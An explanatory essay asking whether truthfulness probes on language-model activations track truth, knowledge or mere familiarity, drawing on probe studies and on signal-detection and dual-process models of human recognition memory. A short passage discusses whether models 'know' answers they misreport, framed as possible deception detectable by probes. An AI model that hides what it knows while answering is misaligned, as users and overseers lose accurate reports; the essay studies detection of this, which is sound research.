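# Do truthfulness probes read familiarity or knowledge?

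## What a truthfulness probe is, and four things it might be reading

A truthfulness probe is a small classifier that estimates whether a statement, or an answer a language model has just given, is true. It uses the model's internal activations, which are numbers the model has already computed while processing the text. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn to predict the next word from large amounts of text, and they sometimes produce false statements in the same confident tone as true ones. Researchers call these errors hallucinations, and a probe could catch them without looking anything up. Probes beat chance on most tests, but researchers disagree about why. The activations may carry information about whether the statement is true or whether the model has learned the fact, or only about how familiar the subject is and how strongly the words are associated.

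### Hidden states, probes and AUROC

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's vector from that vector and those of the tokens before it. A hidden state is one token's vector at one layer. OPT-6.7b, an older open model from Facebook, has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states holds 4,096 numbers.

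The position matters because information moves only forward through the text, as *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) explains. In "Barack Obama was born in Honolulu", the hidden states at "Obama" can hold no information from "Honolulu", while those at "Honolulu" can draw on the whole sentence. Most probes therefore take their input from the end of the statement or the answer.

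To train a probe, a researcher needs statements whose truth is already settled. The researcher runs each one through the model, saves the hidden state $h$ from a chosen layer, and fits a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

comes out close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. This is a linear probe: it multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. The language model itself stays as it was. In a common variant the researcher puts questions to the model, marks its answers right or wrong, and trains the probe on the hidden states behind those answers. Either way, the fitting procedure settles on whatever direction in the space of hidden states best separates the two piles of examples. Nothing in the procedure requires that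 direction to mean "true".

The usual score for a probe is the AUROC. Classifying statements with a probe requires a threshold above which a statement counts as true. Raising the threshold lowers both the hit rate (the share of true statements that pass) and the false-alarm rate (the share of false statements that pass). The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves, and the AUROC is the area under that curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose a probe gives two true statements 0.9 and 0.6, and two false ones 0.7 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

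### The early history

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) made these probes widely known with *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They conjectured that a model that predicts text well should keep some internal record of whether it has just processed a truth or a falsehood, because the text that follows tends to differ. After "The sun orbits the Earth", for example, a good guess is that the writer will call it an old misconception. They assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, including cities, companies and chemical elements. Their classifier, a small nonlinear neural network with three hidden layers, was trained on the hidden states from five topics and tested on the sixth. At the best layer, it averaged 71% accuracy on OPT-6.7b and 83% on Llama 2 7B, where guessing gives 50%. Asking OPT-6.7b directly, with a few worked examples in the prompt, gave about 54%.

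When a probe finds the right answer and the model's output is wrong, the model may "know" the answer and misreport it. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined where such disagreements fell, comparing a linear probe with the answer to which the model gave the higher probability, for two models and three question sets. On GPT-J, the probe was more accurate on all three sets: 62.5% to 61.8% on BoolQ (yes–no questions from web searches), 88.6% to 84.1% on SciQ (science exam questions) and 71.0% to 50.4% on CREAK (factual claims written by crowdworkers).

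Much of that advantage came from better calibration. A well-calibrated source is right about 70% of the time when it gives 70% confidence. The probe came close to this, while the model's probabilities were poorly calibrated on two of the three sets. Most disagreements arose where the probe or the model was unsure. Deception would look like the probe being confidently right while the model was confidently wrong. Such cases were rare except on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. The comparison also favoured the probe because it had seen labelled examples and the model had not. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question–answer pairs, the model's answers beat the probe by 6.9% on SciQ and 4.0% on CREAK, but lost by 1.7% on BoolQ.

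Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) revived the stronger claim a year later in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They let four models answer freely on ten datasets, marked each answer right or wrong, and trained linear probes on the hidden states at the tokens that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, probing these tokens instead of the last generated token raised the AUROC for Mistral-7b-instruct from 0.71 to 0.85. The best method based on output probabilities reached 0.75. The evidence for the title's claim comes from a second experiment, in which they sampled 30 answers to each question and let the probe choose among them. This raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points in some categories, and the gains were largest on questions where the model showed no preference for the correct answer.

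Two results in the same paper fit its title less well. First, a probe trained on one dataset seldom did better on another than output probabilities alone, unless the two datasets called for similar skills. Orgad and colleagues therefore urged caution about deploying such detectors. The result also counts against the single direction for truth that Marks and Tegmark had proposed in 2023. Second, a probe on the last token of the question reached an AUROC of 0.76 on TriviaQA before the model had produced any of its answer. The model picked its most probable word at each step, so the question determined the answer, and the hidden state may have held a trace of it. But Orgad and colleagues suggest that the signal reflects the model's general ability to answer the question, which is different from the truth of an answer.

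Whether hidden states hold more information than the output is still contested. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reported that a direction computed from fifty labelled examples detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.693, against 0.578 for output probabilities. The paper has since been retitled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not* (October 2026), which points to the opposite conclusion, so the earlier figures are weak evidence that hidden states hold more.

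### Four quantities that usually rise and fall together

A simple fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Barack Obama", "was born in" and "Honolulu". *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses Obama's birthplace to show how a model can go wrong about someone who appears thousands of times in its training text. Chicago appears near Obama's name so often that a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Lisbon would be equally false, but little in the training text links it to Obama.

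A probe that scores the Honolulu sentence above the Lisbon one could be responding to any of four things. *Subject familiarity* is how much the subject appeared in the model's training data, whatever the text said about it. It is high for Obama in every sentence about him. *Association strength* is how strongly the model links the subject and object, whatever the relation between them. It is high for Obama with both Honolulu and Chicago. *Knowledge of the fact* means the model has learned this subject, relation and object together, even if it fails to produce the object when asked. *Truth* depends only on the world, not on anything inside the model.

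Two more cases help separate truth from the other things a probe might be reading. Cheang and colleagues give the example of Brenda Johnston, an obscure person about whom the model has learned nothing. A sentence that correctly names her birthplace is true, but the model has no knowledge of it. The reverse case is a misconception that people repeat so often that any model will have learned it. An example is "Humans have five senses", which is false because people also sense balance, temperature and the position of their limbs. Philosophers reserve the word "knowledge" for truths, but here it covers whatever the model has learned as a fact, right or wrong.

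| Statement | Subject familiarity | Association strength | Knowledge of the fact | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, born in Honolulu | high | high | yes | true |
| Obama, born in Chicago | high | high | no | false |
| Obama, born in Lisbon | high | low | no | false |
| Brenda Johnston, born in her real birthplace | low | low | no | true |
| Humans have five senses | high | high | yes | false |

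In ordinary test sets, most items resemble the Honolulu sentence, the Lisbon sentence, or a wrong guess about someone like Brenda Johnston, and the four quantities mostly agree on these. Which of them could explain a good score depends on how the researcher built the set. Azaria and Mitchell made most of their false statements by swapping in a value from another row of the same table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". Every subject therefore appears in both true and false statements, so subject familiarity alone cannot separate them. Association strength can, because a value drawn at random will usually be weakly associated with the subject, like Lisbon, and seldom strongly associated but wrong, like Chicago.

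Probes trained on a model's own answers have the opposite weakness. Each question comes with one answer, and the model tends to fail on obscure subjects, so a probe can do well by sorting questions into easy and hard. Several results from 2026 suggest that much of the published performance comes from this sorting. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether one model would answer correctly from the hidden states of a different model reading the same question. On full test sets, the other model's states worked about as well as the model's own for two of three models on factual questions, and for all three on mathematics. Another model's hidden states can reflect how well known a subject is, but not what the first model in particular learned.

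Ashuach and colleagues also found a small model-specific signal that sharing does not explain. The models agreed on about 80% of factual questions, meaning both were right or both were wrong, and this agreement hides any private signal. On the questions where they differed, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% in every pairing of models and factual datasets. No such advantage appeared in mathematics.

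Two other comparisons gave similar results. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states improved the prediction of correct answers by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt alone, which is within the experiment's noise. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to information from the output raised the AUROC by 0.002 to 0.06. In one of that paper's two tasks, the label depended on whether an identifier existed in a fixed database, and the identity of the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen. A probe may therefore need to do little more than distinguish identifiers to reach a similar score on that task.

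### Levinstein and Herrmann's objection

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann had raised the general worry in 2023. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers on LLaMA 30b and got similar accuracies, from 69% to 97% depending on topic and layer. Then they negated some of the test statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Classifiers trained only on un-negated statements scored between 37% and 41% on the negated scientific facts, which is worse than guessing. Adding the un-negated versions of those facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set raised this to between 53% and 60%.

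Accuracy below 50% means that the classifier often gave the negated sentence the label that was correct for the original. This would be expected if it responded to association strength, because adding "doesn't" reverses the truth of the sentence but leaves "earth", "orbit" and "sun" as closely associated as before. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude only that the classifiers had learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not elsewhere.

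They compare this to a classifier that learns to tell cows from camels in photographs where every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. The classifier may learn to detect the ground instead of the animal. Researchers can fix this by collecting photographs of cows on sand. A similar fix is harder for truth, because they can only use statements that people can label with certainty and that the model has plausibly learned. Within that set, many properties nearly coincide with truth, such as "true and commonly believed", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "accepted by the scientific community". Labelling errors make the problem worse, because a probe that tracks common belief will then match the labels better than one that tracks truth. Their example of an imperfect item, the sentence about five senses, comes from Azaria and Mitchell's scientific facts.

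Doing without labels does not get round the problem. Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed in 2022 to train a probe on pairs made up of a statement and its negation, and to ask only that its two probabilities sum to 1 and lie far from 0.5. But for a statement $x$ and any property $P$ of it,

$$\Pr(x \wedge P) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P) = 1,$$

so "true and commonly believed" meets the first condition exactly as well as "true" does. When Levinstein and Herrmann ran the method on LLaMA 30b, the probes satisfied both conditions almost perfectly and were right 50% to 57% of the time. Most of them had simply learned which sentence of the pair contained the negation.

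The argument leaves open whether a probe with a good score reads truth, and better-chosen test statements can rule out the rival properties one at a time. Azaria and Mitchell have a small piece of evidence in favor of truth. OPT-6.7b gave "The Earth is flat" a higher probability than "The world is round and rotates", presumably because the first sentence is common in its training text, yet the classifier scored the flat-Earth sentence at 0.03 and the other at 0.62. So the classifier was not measuring how often a string of words occurs, but it may still have been measuring what people commonly believe, since most writers who mention a flat Earth do so to deny it.

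### What a warning system would miss

Azaria and Mitchell proposed running their classifier alongside a chatbot to flag doubtful statements for the user or delete them and try again. They hoped this would increase people's trust in the system's output. Whether that trust would be justified depends on what the classifier reads. A probe that reads knowledge of the fact would catch both the Chicago and Lisbon errors, and would miss only errors that the model shares with its training text. A probe that reads association strength would catch the Lisbon error but give the Chicago one a high score. It would also tend to flag true statements about people like Brenda Johnston.

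The overall AUROC can hide all this. Suppose a probe ranks true statements above unassociated errors 95% of the time but does no better than chance against associated ones. If one in five false statements is an associated error, the probe's AUROC is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86, which looks respectable even though the probe can't tell a fifth of the errors from true statements. Cheang and colleagues also found that associated errors cluster on popular subjects, which are presumably the ones people ask about most.

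Azaria and Mitchell found an early hint of the problem when they tested their classifier on 245 statements that OPT-6.7b had written. The classifier labeled about 70% of them true, although fewer than half were. They noted that it might be labeling any plausible sentence as true.

### The man on the bus

Psychologists have studied a similar confusion in people for decades. Broers and Busch (2020) retell George Mandler's well-known example in *The effect of intrinsic image memorability on recollection and familiarity*. A passenger on a bus sees a man's face and is confident of knowing him, but cannot say who he is. After searching memory, the passenger may then remember that he is the butcher from the local supermarket. The first state is familiarity, a graded sense of having met something before. The second is recollection, the retrieval of particular details.

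The sentence that puts Obama's birth in Chicago resembles the face on the bus. The link between the man and the city is strong and real, but the detail of how they are connected is missing. The parallel is limited, because the passenger can tell that the name is missing, whereas a language model will often complete the sentence anyway. Memory researchers also usually ask whether a person has seen an item before, not whether a statement is true. Still, they have long had to decide from a set of confidence scores whether someone recollected an item or merely found it familiar. One of their main tools is the ROC curve, because dual-process theory, which treats familiarity and recollection as separate processes, predicts that each affects the curve's shape differently.

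## Models of human recognition memory and the curves they predict

In the standard laboratory test of recognition memory, participants study a list of words or pictures and later see the same items mixed with new ones. They call each item "old" if they think it was on the list and "new" if not. Usually they also rate their confidence, often on a six-point scale from 1 ("sure new") to 6 ("sure old"). A test of a truthfulness probe has the same form, with true statements in place of old items and the probe's score in place of the confidence rating.

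*Forgetting tracked by recognition of pictures* (Laming, 2021) describes one such experiment. Thirty-three students viewed 1,000 colour slides for six seconds each, then took ten tests over about four months. Each test mixed 100 of the original slides with 100 new ones, and the students rated every slide on a six-point scale.

### From ratings to a curve

Suppose a participant gives the ratings in the table below. To draw the ROC curve, a researcher first counts only the 6s as "old" responses, then the 6s and 5s, then everything from 4 up, and so on. Each step is a more lenient threshold and gives one hit rate and one false-alarm rate.

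| Rating | Old items given this rating | New items given this rating | Hit rate (this rating or higher) | False-alarm rate (this rating or higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, sure old | 58.5% | 6.7% | 58.5% | 6.7% |
| 5, probably old | 11.5% | 9.2% | 70.0% | 15.9% |
| 4, maybe old | 11.5% | 15.0% | 81.5% | 30.9% |
| 3, maybe new | 9.0% | 19.1% | 90.5% | 50.0% |
| 2, probably new | 5.5% | 19.1% | 96.0% | 69.1% |
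| 1, sure new | 4.0% | 30.9% | 100% | 100% |

Six ratings give five informative points, because the last point always falls where both rates are 100%. The left end of the curve depends on the most confident "old" responses and the right end on the most confident "new" responses. Two participants can therefore have differently shaped curves with the same area under them, if one is especially accurate when sure that an item is old and the other when sure that it is new.

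### Signal detection with equal variances

The simplest account of these ratings comes from signal detection theory, which treats memory as a single graded quantity, usually called strength or familiarity. New items have some strength too, because certain words and pictures seem familiar before the experiment begins. Studying an item adds to its strength. In this model, the strengths of old items and new items follow two normal distributions (bell curves) of the same width. The distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations, is $d'$ ("d-prime").

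Put the two centres at $d'/2$ and $-d'/2$, and suppose that the participant says "old" whenever an item's strength exceeds a criterion $c$. Write $\Phi(x)$ for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$, so that $\Phi(0) = 0.5$ and $\Phi(1) \approx 0.84$. Then

$$\text{hit rate} = \Phi(d'/2 - c), \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \Phi(-d'/2 - c).$$

A cautious participant has a high $c$ and so makes few hits and few false alarms. Each boundary between two confidence ratings acts as a separate criterion, so one participant's ratings trace the whole curve. The curve bows above the chance diagonal and is symmetric about the line from the top left corner to the bottom right.

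The symmetry is easier to check after converting both rates to z-scores. The z-score of a proportion $p$ is the $x$ for which $\Phi(x) = p$, so this step simply undoes $\Phi$. It turns the two equations into $z(\text{hit}) = d'/2 - c$ and $z(\text{false alarm}) = -d'/2 - c$, and subtracting one from the other gives

$$z(\text{hit}) = z(\text{false alarm}) + d'.$$

The z-ROC, which plots the z-score of the hit rate against the z-score of the false-alarm rate, is therefore a straight line with a slope of exactly 1, and $d'$ is its height where the false-alarm rate is 50%. A participant with 69% hits and 31% false alarms has z-scores of 0.5 and −0.5, so $d'$ is 1.

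According to Ashby (2024), ROCs from the old/new task are curved, as the model predicts, but the slope of the z-ROC is typically below the predicted value of 1, and researchers commonly take 0.8 as representative. The ROC is higher on its left side than a symmetric curve would be, because participants do better with their most confident "old" responses than the model's equally wide bell curves predict.

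### Signal detection with unequal variances

The smallest repair is to let the old items vary more in strength than the new ones. Put the new items at a mean of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the old items at a mean of $\mu$ with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. With a criterion at $k$,

$$\text{hit rate} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu - k}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \Phi(-k).$$

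Since $z(\text{false alarm}) = -k$, it follows that

$$z(\text{hit}) = \frac{\mu}{\sigma} + \frac{1}{\sigma}\, z(\text{false alarm}).$$

The z-ROC is still straight, but its slope is now $1/\sigma$, the standard deviation of the new items divided by that of the old items. A slope of 0.8 means the old items' standard deviation is 1.25 times that of the new items.

One explanation for the extra spread is that study adds more strength to some items than to others, perhaps because a participant's attention wanders. If the added amount varies independently of the strength the item already had, its variance adds to the variance of that strength. A slope of 0.8 would then require the added amount to have a standard deviation of 0.75, since $1 + 0.75^2 = 1.25^2$.

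### The high-threshold model

An older model has no graded strength at all. With probability $R$, a participant recognises an old item outright. In every other case, including all new items, memory supplies nothing, and the participant guesses "old" with some probability $g$. Then

$$\text{hit rate} = R + (1 - R)\,g, \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = g.$$

Replacing $g$ in the first equation with the false-alarm rate gives a straight line that starts at a height of $R$ on the left edge and ends in the top right corner. The z-scores of the same points form a curve. Solving for $R$ gives $R = (\text{hit} - \text{false alarm})/(1 - \text{false alarm})$, a formula psychologists long used to correct test scores for guessing. With 70% hits and 50% false alarms, for example, the participant recognised 40% of the old items.

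Recognition ROCs are nearly always curved, and psychologists gave up the model largely for that reason. But Laming points out that the model predicts a straight line only if participants give every recognised item the top rating. If they spread recognised items over "definitely old", "probably old" and "possibly old", the first few points rise step by step and the ROC bends, even though recognition is still all or nothing. He thinks this happens in practice because people judge each picture relative to the one before it. After a confident "new" response, they may rate a recognised picture only partway up the scale.

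### Yonelinas's dual-process model

Andrew Yonelinas, a psychologist at the University of California, Davis, combined the threshold and bell-curve models in 1994. Yonelinas (2001) describes recollection as a threshold process that retrieves qualitative information about the study event and leads to high-confidence responses, and familiarity as a signal-detection process that supports a wider range of confidence.

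The formula follows from sorting the old items into two groups. The participant recollects a share $R$ of them and calls these "old" at every criterion. The other $1 - R$ have only their familiarity, so the participant calls them "old" as often as the equal-variance model predicts. New items have nothing to recollect:

$$\text{hit rate} = R + (1 - R)\,\Phi(d'/2 - c), \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \Phi(-d'/2 - c).$$

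Both simpler models are special cases. Setting $R = 0$ gives equal-variance signal detection, and setting $d' = 0$ gives the high-threshold line.

The ratings in the table above came from this model, with $R = 0.4$, $d' = 1$ and criteria at 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1. At the strictest criterion the false-alarm rate is $\Phi(-1.5) = 0.067$ and the hit rate is $0.4 + 0.6 \times \Phi(-0.5) = 0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.309 = 0.585$. The next table lists all five points with their z-scores. Its last column gives the hit rates that an unequal-variance model with $\mu = 1.72$ and $\sigma = 1.30$ predicts at the same false-alarm rates.

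| Criterion $c$ | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | z(false alarm) | z(hit) | Hit rate, unequal-variance model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.067 | 0.585 | −1.50 | 0.22 | 0.567 |
| 0.5 | 0.159 | 0.700 | −1.00 | 0.52 | 0.710 |
| 0.0 | 0.309 | 0.815 | −0.50 | 0.90 | 0.826 |
| −0.5 | 0.500 | 0.905 | 0.00 | 1.31 | 0.907 |
| −1.0 | 0.691 | 0.960 | 0.50 | 1.75 | 0.956 |

The best straight line through the five z-scored points has a slope of 0.77, which is close to typical for real data. But the slope between neighbouring points increases from left to right, from 0.62 to 0.74, 0.83 and 0.88. Memory researchers call a curve with this upward bend a "U-shaped" z-ROC, although it only levels off at the left and never turns back up. As the criterion gets stricter, false alarms can fall towards zero while the hit rate stays above 0.4, the share of recollected items. With a lenient criterion, most old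 items would pass on familiarity alone, so recollection adds little and the slope approaches 1.

The bend could distinguish the two leading models, since the unequal-variance model predicts a straight z-ROC, but the difference is small. The last column of the table is always within 1.8 percentage points of the dual-process hit rates, while a hit rate near 0.585 from 100 old items has a standard error of about 5 points. Pooling a whole group's responses would reduce this error. Laming's 33 students gave 3,300 responses to old slides on each test, which lowers the standard error to about 0.9 points if the responses are independent.

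The area under the curve does not separate recollection from familiarity either. For the dual-process model it is $R + (1 - R)\,\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, which comes to 0.86 in this example. A participant with no recollection and a $d'$ of 1.5 would also have an area of 0.86.

### Rejecting new items with certainty

People can sometimes recollect that an item is new. Someone who remembers that a square was blue can reject a yellow one with full confidence. The extended model adds a second probability for this:

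$$\text{hit rate} = R_{\text{old}} + (1 - R_{\text{old}})\,\Phi(d'/2 - c), \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = (1 - R_{\text{new}})\,\Phi(-d'/2 - c).$$

The false-alarm rate can no longer exceed $1 - R_{\text{new}}$, however lenient the criterion, so the curve reaches the top of the plot before the right-hand corner. If only $R_{\text{new}}$ is above zero, the ROC is the mirror image of the earlier one. With $R_{\text{new}} = 0.4$ and $d' = 1$, the slope of the z-ROC is about 1.3 instead of 0.77. If the two probabilities are equal, the ROC is symmetric again and the average slope of the z-ROC is 1 even when the participant recollects a good deal, so a slope of 1 does not prove that recollection is absent.

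Stephanie Norris and Yonelinas (2026) tested the extension on visual working memory, the ability to hold in mind what one has just seen. In their experiments, reported in *Memory's double take*, participants saw five coloured squares for one second and, half a second later, a second set of five. They rated on a six-point scale whether the second set was the "same" or "different", and a correct "same" counted as a hit.

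In one version, either all five squares kept their colours or one square changed. Participants could answer "different" with certainty if they noticed one change, but they had to remember all five squares to answer "same" with certainty. In the other version, either all five colours were new or one had stayed the same, so noticing one match was enough to answer "same" with certainty. The model predicts a z-ROC slope above 1 for the first version and below 1 for the second. The average slopes were 1.55 and 0.70 with 24 participants, and 1.57 and 0.56 in a replication with 28 other participants.

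An earlier study by the same pair, *Change detection and repetition detection reflect functionally distinct forms of visual working memory* (2025), varied the type of test while keeping the colours and participants the same. The slope was 1.56 when participants judged a whole array and 0.80 when they judged whether a single colour had appeared anywhere in it. It was 1.01 when they judged one square in its original position, where remembering the square's colour helps equally with a "same" and a "different" response. This last slope was less stable, and dropped to 0.82 when participants took each type of test in a separate block.

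These experiments make it unlikely that any single fixed curve describes recognition. The curve's shape also depends strongly on how the test is designed, since the same people, tested with the same kind of squares, produced slopes both above and below 1.

### Remember/know judgements

A more direct method is to ask people what their recognition was like. The psychologist Endel Tulving introduced the remember/know procedure for this in 1985. After calling an item old, participants say "remember" if they recall some detail of having studied it, and "know" if it only seems familiar.

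If recollection and familiarity are separate processes, the share of "know" responses understates familiarity, because a participant can give that response only when recollection has failed. The usual correction divides the share of "know" responses by the share of items not called "remember". If a participant says "remember" to 40% of the old items and "know" to 30%, the estimate of familiarity is 0.30/0.60, or 50%. If recognition instead depends on a single memory strength, a "remember" response means that the item passed a higher criterion than a "know" response requires.

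Norris and Yonelinas used a version of this in their second 2026 experiment. Participants said whether they had "perceived" a particular change or repetition or only "sensed" that there was one. Across participants, the recollection estimate from the ROC correlated with "perceive" reports (0.61 in one test, 0.75 in the other) but close to zero with "sense" reports. The familiarity estimate correlated with "sense" reports at 0.78 and 0.79. This is decent evidence that the estimates relate to a difference people notice in themselves. However, the correlations are imprecise with 28 participants, and the two measures were not fully independent because the same people gave the confidence ratings and the reports on the same trials.

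Broers and Busch used both methods to find out why some photographs are more memorable than others. In their first experiment, the ROC data showed stronger memory for memorable photographs, but no specific effect on recollection or familiarity. A second experiment, designed to make the photographs easier to take in, found an effect on recollection. The remember/know judgements agreed on average, but people recognised some individual photographs at high rates through familiarity alone. Averaging over items can therefore hide differences in how people recognise them.

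### The dispute over asymmetric curves

Almost all researchers in this field accept that remembering the butcher's name is a different experience from merely finding his face familiar. They disagree about what makes the ROC asymmetric. Yonelinas and his colleagues treat the asymmetry as a measure of recollection. John Wixted and others take it as a sign that old items vary more than new ones on a single scale of memory strength, to which recollected details and familiarity may both contribute.

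Yonelinas, Dobbins and colleagues (1996) made an early case for two processes in *Signal-detection, threshold, and dual-process models of recognition memory*. They varied how often participants saw the items and how deeply they processed them, then compared the resulting ROCs with several models. One argument from this line of work is that the slope and height of the z-ROC can change separately. Yonelinas's laboratory at UC Davis concludes on its page *Receiver Operating Characteristics (ROCs)* that item recognition needs at least two independent components. That rules out the equal-variance model, which has only $d'$ to adjust, but not the unequal-variance model, whose $\mu$ and $\sigma$ can also change separately.

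Stronger evidence comes from conditions in which one process disappears and the other remains. Hawkins, Venezia and colleagues (2024) extended the method to hearing in *Recollection and familiarity support auditory working memory*. Participants heard two sounds a second apart and rated whether they were the same. A change of syllable, from "beet" to "bait", was easier to detect than a change of pitch or location, and in the fitted model this advantage came entirely from recollection. With pure tones, both processes contributed under normal conditions, but when the tones were brief and masked by noise, estimated recollection disappeared and familiarity remained. Earlier work with pictures had found the same pattern, with ROCs that became symmetric when the images were brief and masked.

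The two models' predictions conflict outright only on the U-shape. *Aging Selectively Impairs Recollection in Recognition Memory for Pictures* (Howard, Bessette-Symons and colleagues, 2006) found curved z-ROCs for long-term memory in both younger and older adults. The dual-process model fitted both groups' data significantly better than the unequal-variance model, and it estimated less recollection in the older adults.

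By contrast, Wixted (2007), in *Dual-process theory and signal-detection theory of recognition memory*, reviewed direct comparisons and concluded that the unequal-variance model fits better than the dual-process model. He granted that both models describe ROCs accurately and that only the dual-process model gives separate estimates of recollection and familiarity. The better fit is weaker evidence than it sounds because, as Broers and Busch point out, the unequal-variance model is more flexible and so starts with an advantage on almost any data. Instead of relying on fit alone, they checked which model's parameters tracked the memorability of the photographs.

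The assumption that recollection is all or nothing is also disputed. If it were true, people should be accurate about the details of an event when they are highly confident and no better than chance otherwise. *Recollection Is a Continuous Process* argues that accuracy instead rises gradually with confidence. Graded recollection would be compatible with signal detection theory, which would remove much of the disagreement between the two camps.

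The unequal-variance model is also incomplete, because it does not explain why old items vary more in strength than new ones. In *The unequal variance signal-detection model of recognition memory*, Spanton and Berry (2020) tested whether the reason is that study strengthens some items more than others. Their three experiments compared fixed with variable study times, distractions at regular and irregular intervals, and word lists with narrow and wide ranges of word frequency. Their follow-up, *Does variability in recognition memory scale with mean memory strength or encoding variability in the UVSD model?* (2022), concluded that uneven strengthening cannot be the whole explanation. The spread of the old items grew mainly with their average strength. In the experiment where more varied items did increase the spread, they also made old and new items easier to tell apart, so the two effects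 could not be separated.

The pattern was similar for Laming's slides. As the students forgot them over four months, the average strength of the old slides fell and the asymmetry shrank. The standard deviation of the old slides was 1 plus about 0.275 times the difference between their mean and that of the new slides. The dual-process model accounts for this pattern if recollection fades with time. The unequal-variance model can describe the pattern but does not explain it.

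Onyper and colleagues (2010) tested both models on words and on travel scenes and found that neither satisfactorily explained the results for both kinds of material. People may also differ in the processes they use. *Stimulus Effects and the Mediation of Recognition Memory* recounts an earlier comparison by Kapucu, Macmillan and Rotello in which some participants seemed to rely on graded strength alone, while others also used an all-or-nothing process.

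Laming thinks the argument is mostly about words, since the two models are "simply alternative formulations of the same data". He considers five related points on a curve far too few to identify the process behind them, unless an experimenter could also observe recognition directly, independently of the rating. Norris and Yonelinas favour the dual-process model but largely agree about the curves. They write that the two models can produce virtually identical ROCs when recollection and familiarity both contribute, and that comparing their fit is not very useful.

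The choice of model often makes no practical difference. In *Effect of frontal lobe lesions on the recollection and familiarity components of recognition memory* (2008), MacPherson, Bozzali and colleagues tested 24 patients with frontal lobe damage and 33 healthy people on photographs of buildings. The patients showed weaker familiarity but normal recollection in the dual-process analysis, and lower sensitivity but a normal ratio of variances in the signal-detection analysis.

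The choice does matter for symmetric curves. Williams, Brady and colleagues (2022) asked people to detect changes in visual working memory and found strong support for an equal-variance model with no all-or-nothing component. Norris and Yonelinas would read a symmetric curve as a possible balance between $R_{\text{old}}$ and $R_{\text{new}}$. Slope alone cannot distinguish these explanations. A balance would still bend the z-ROC, but only slightly, and such a small bend is again hard to measure.

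### What the shape can identify

An ROC depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching or squeezing the strength scale without changing that order leaves the ROC unchanged. A single graded signal can therefore reproduce any ROC exactly, without a second process. If the new items are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a share $1 - t$ of them lies above any point $t$. The old items can then be distributed so that the share above $t$ equals the ROC's hit rate at a false-alarm rate of $1 - t$. The four models make different predictions only because each also assumes either that graded strength follows a bell curve or that there is no graded strength.

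*Extreme-Value Signal Detection Theory for Recognition Memory* (2026) argues that psychologists assume bell curves more from habit than from theoretical need. It proposes the Gumbel distribution for minima instead, which has a longer tail on the low side. Old and new items have the same spread, and a single number $g'$ measures how far apart they are. The hit rate is then the false-alarm rate raised to the power $e^{-g'}$. With $g' = 0.69$, the hit rate is the square root of the false-alarm rate. At the false-alarm rates in the table above, this gives a z-ROC with a slope of 0.80 and a very slight upward bend. One graded signal can therefore produce the typical slope of recognition data without recollection or extra variance.

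A test that does not depend on fitting a curve supported the model. In it, participants chose among sets of items of different sizes. The results of a similar test in visual working memory were less favorable to the model. According to *Are Recognition Decisions in Visual Working Memory Different …?*, which compares these decisions with those in long-term memory, the model predicts that larger sets should help people pick out a studied item but should not affect how well they pick out a new one. Accuracy seemed to rise in both cases, though the results were ambiguous and the design may have had confounds.

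A clearly asymmetric curve rules out a single signal with equal bell curves, and a clearly curved z-ROC rules out a single signal with either equal or unequal bell curves. But the shape cannot identify the cause, and the most ordinary alternative cause is a test that mixes easy items with hard ones.

Brady, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Variable Stimuli and Tests Generate Variable Confidence*, showed this with coloured squares. In one condition, participants always had three colours to remember. In the other, the number varied from one to six, and overall performance was the same. The dual-process model gave a recollection estimate below 0.01 for the fixed condition and 0.31 for the mixed one. The researchers got the same kind of result when they always showed four colours and varied how much the wrong colours differed from the right ones. Mixing had produced more high-confidence responses,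 which raised the model's recollection estimate. They concluded that confidence ratings alone cannot measure recollection, and that researchers need independent evidence, such as memory for the context in which an item appeared.

A purely graded signal can produce almost the same curve as the dual-process example. Suppose 40% of the old items are very easy, with a $d'$ of 4, and the other 60% are ordinary, with a $d'$ of 1. At the false-alarm rates in the table above, the hit rates differ from those of the dual-process example by less than 0.3 percentage points, and the curve also bends upward. In effect, $R$ in the dual-process formula is the share of old items that lie far above all the new ones, whatever the cause.

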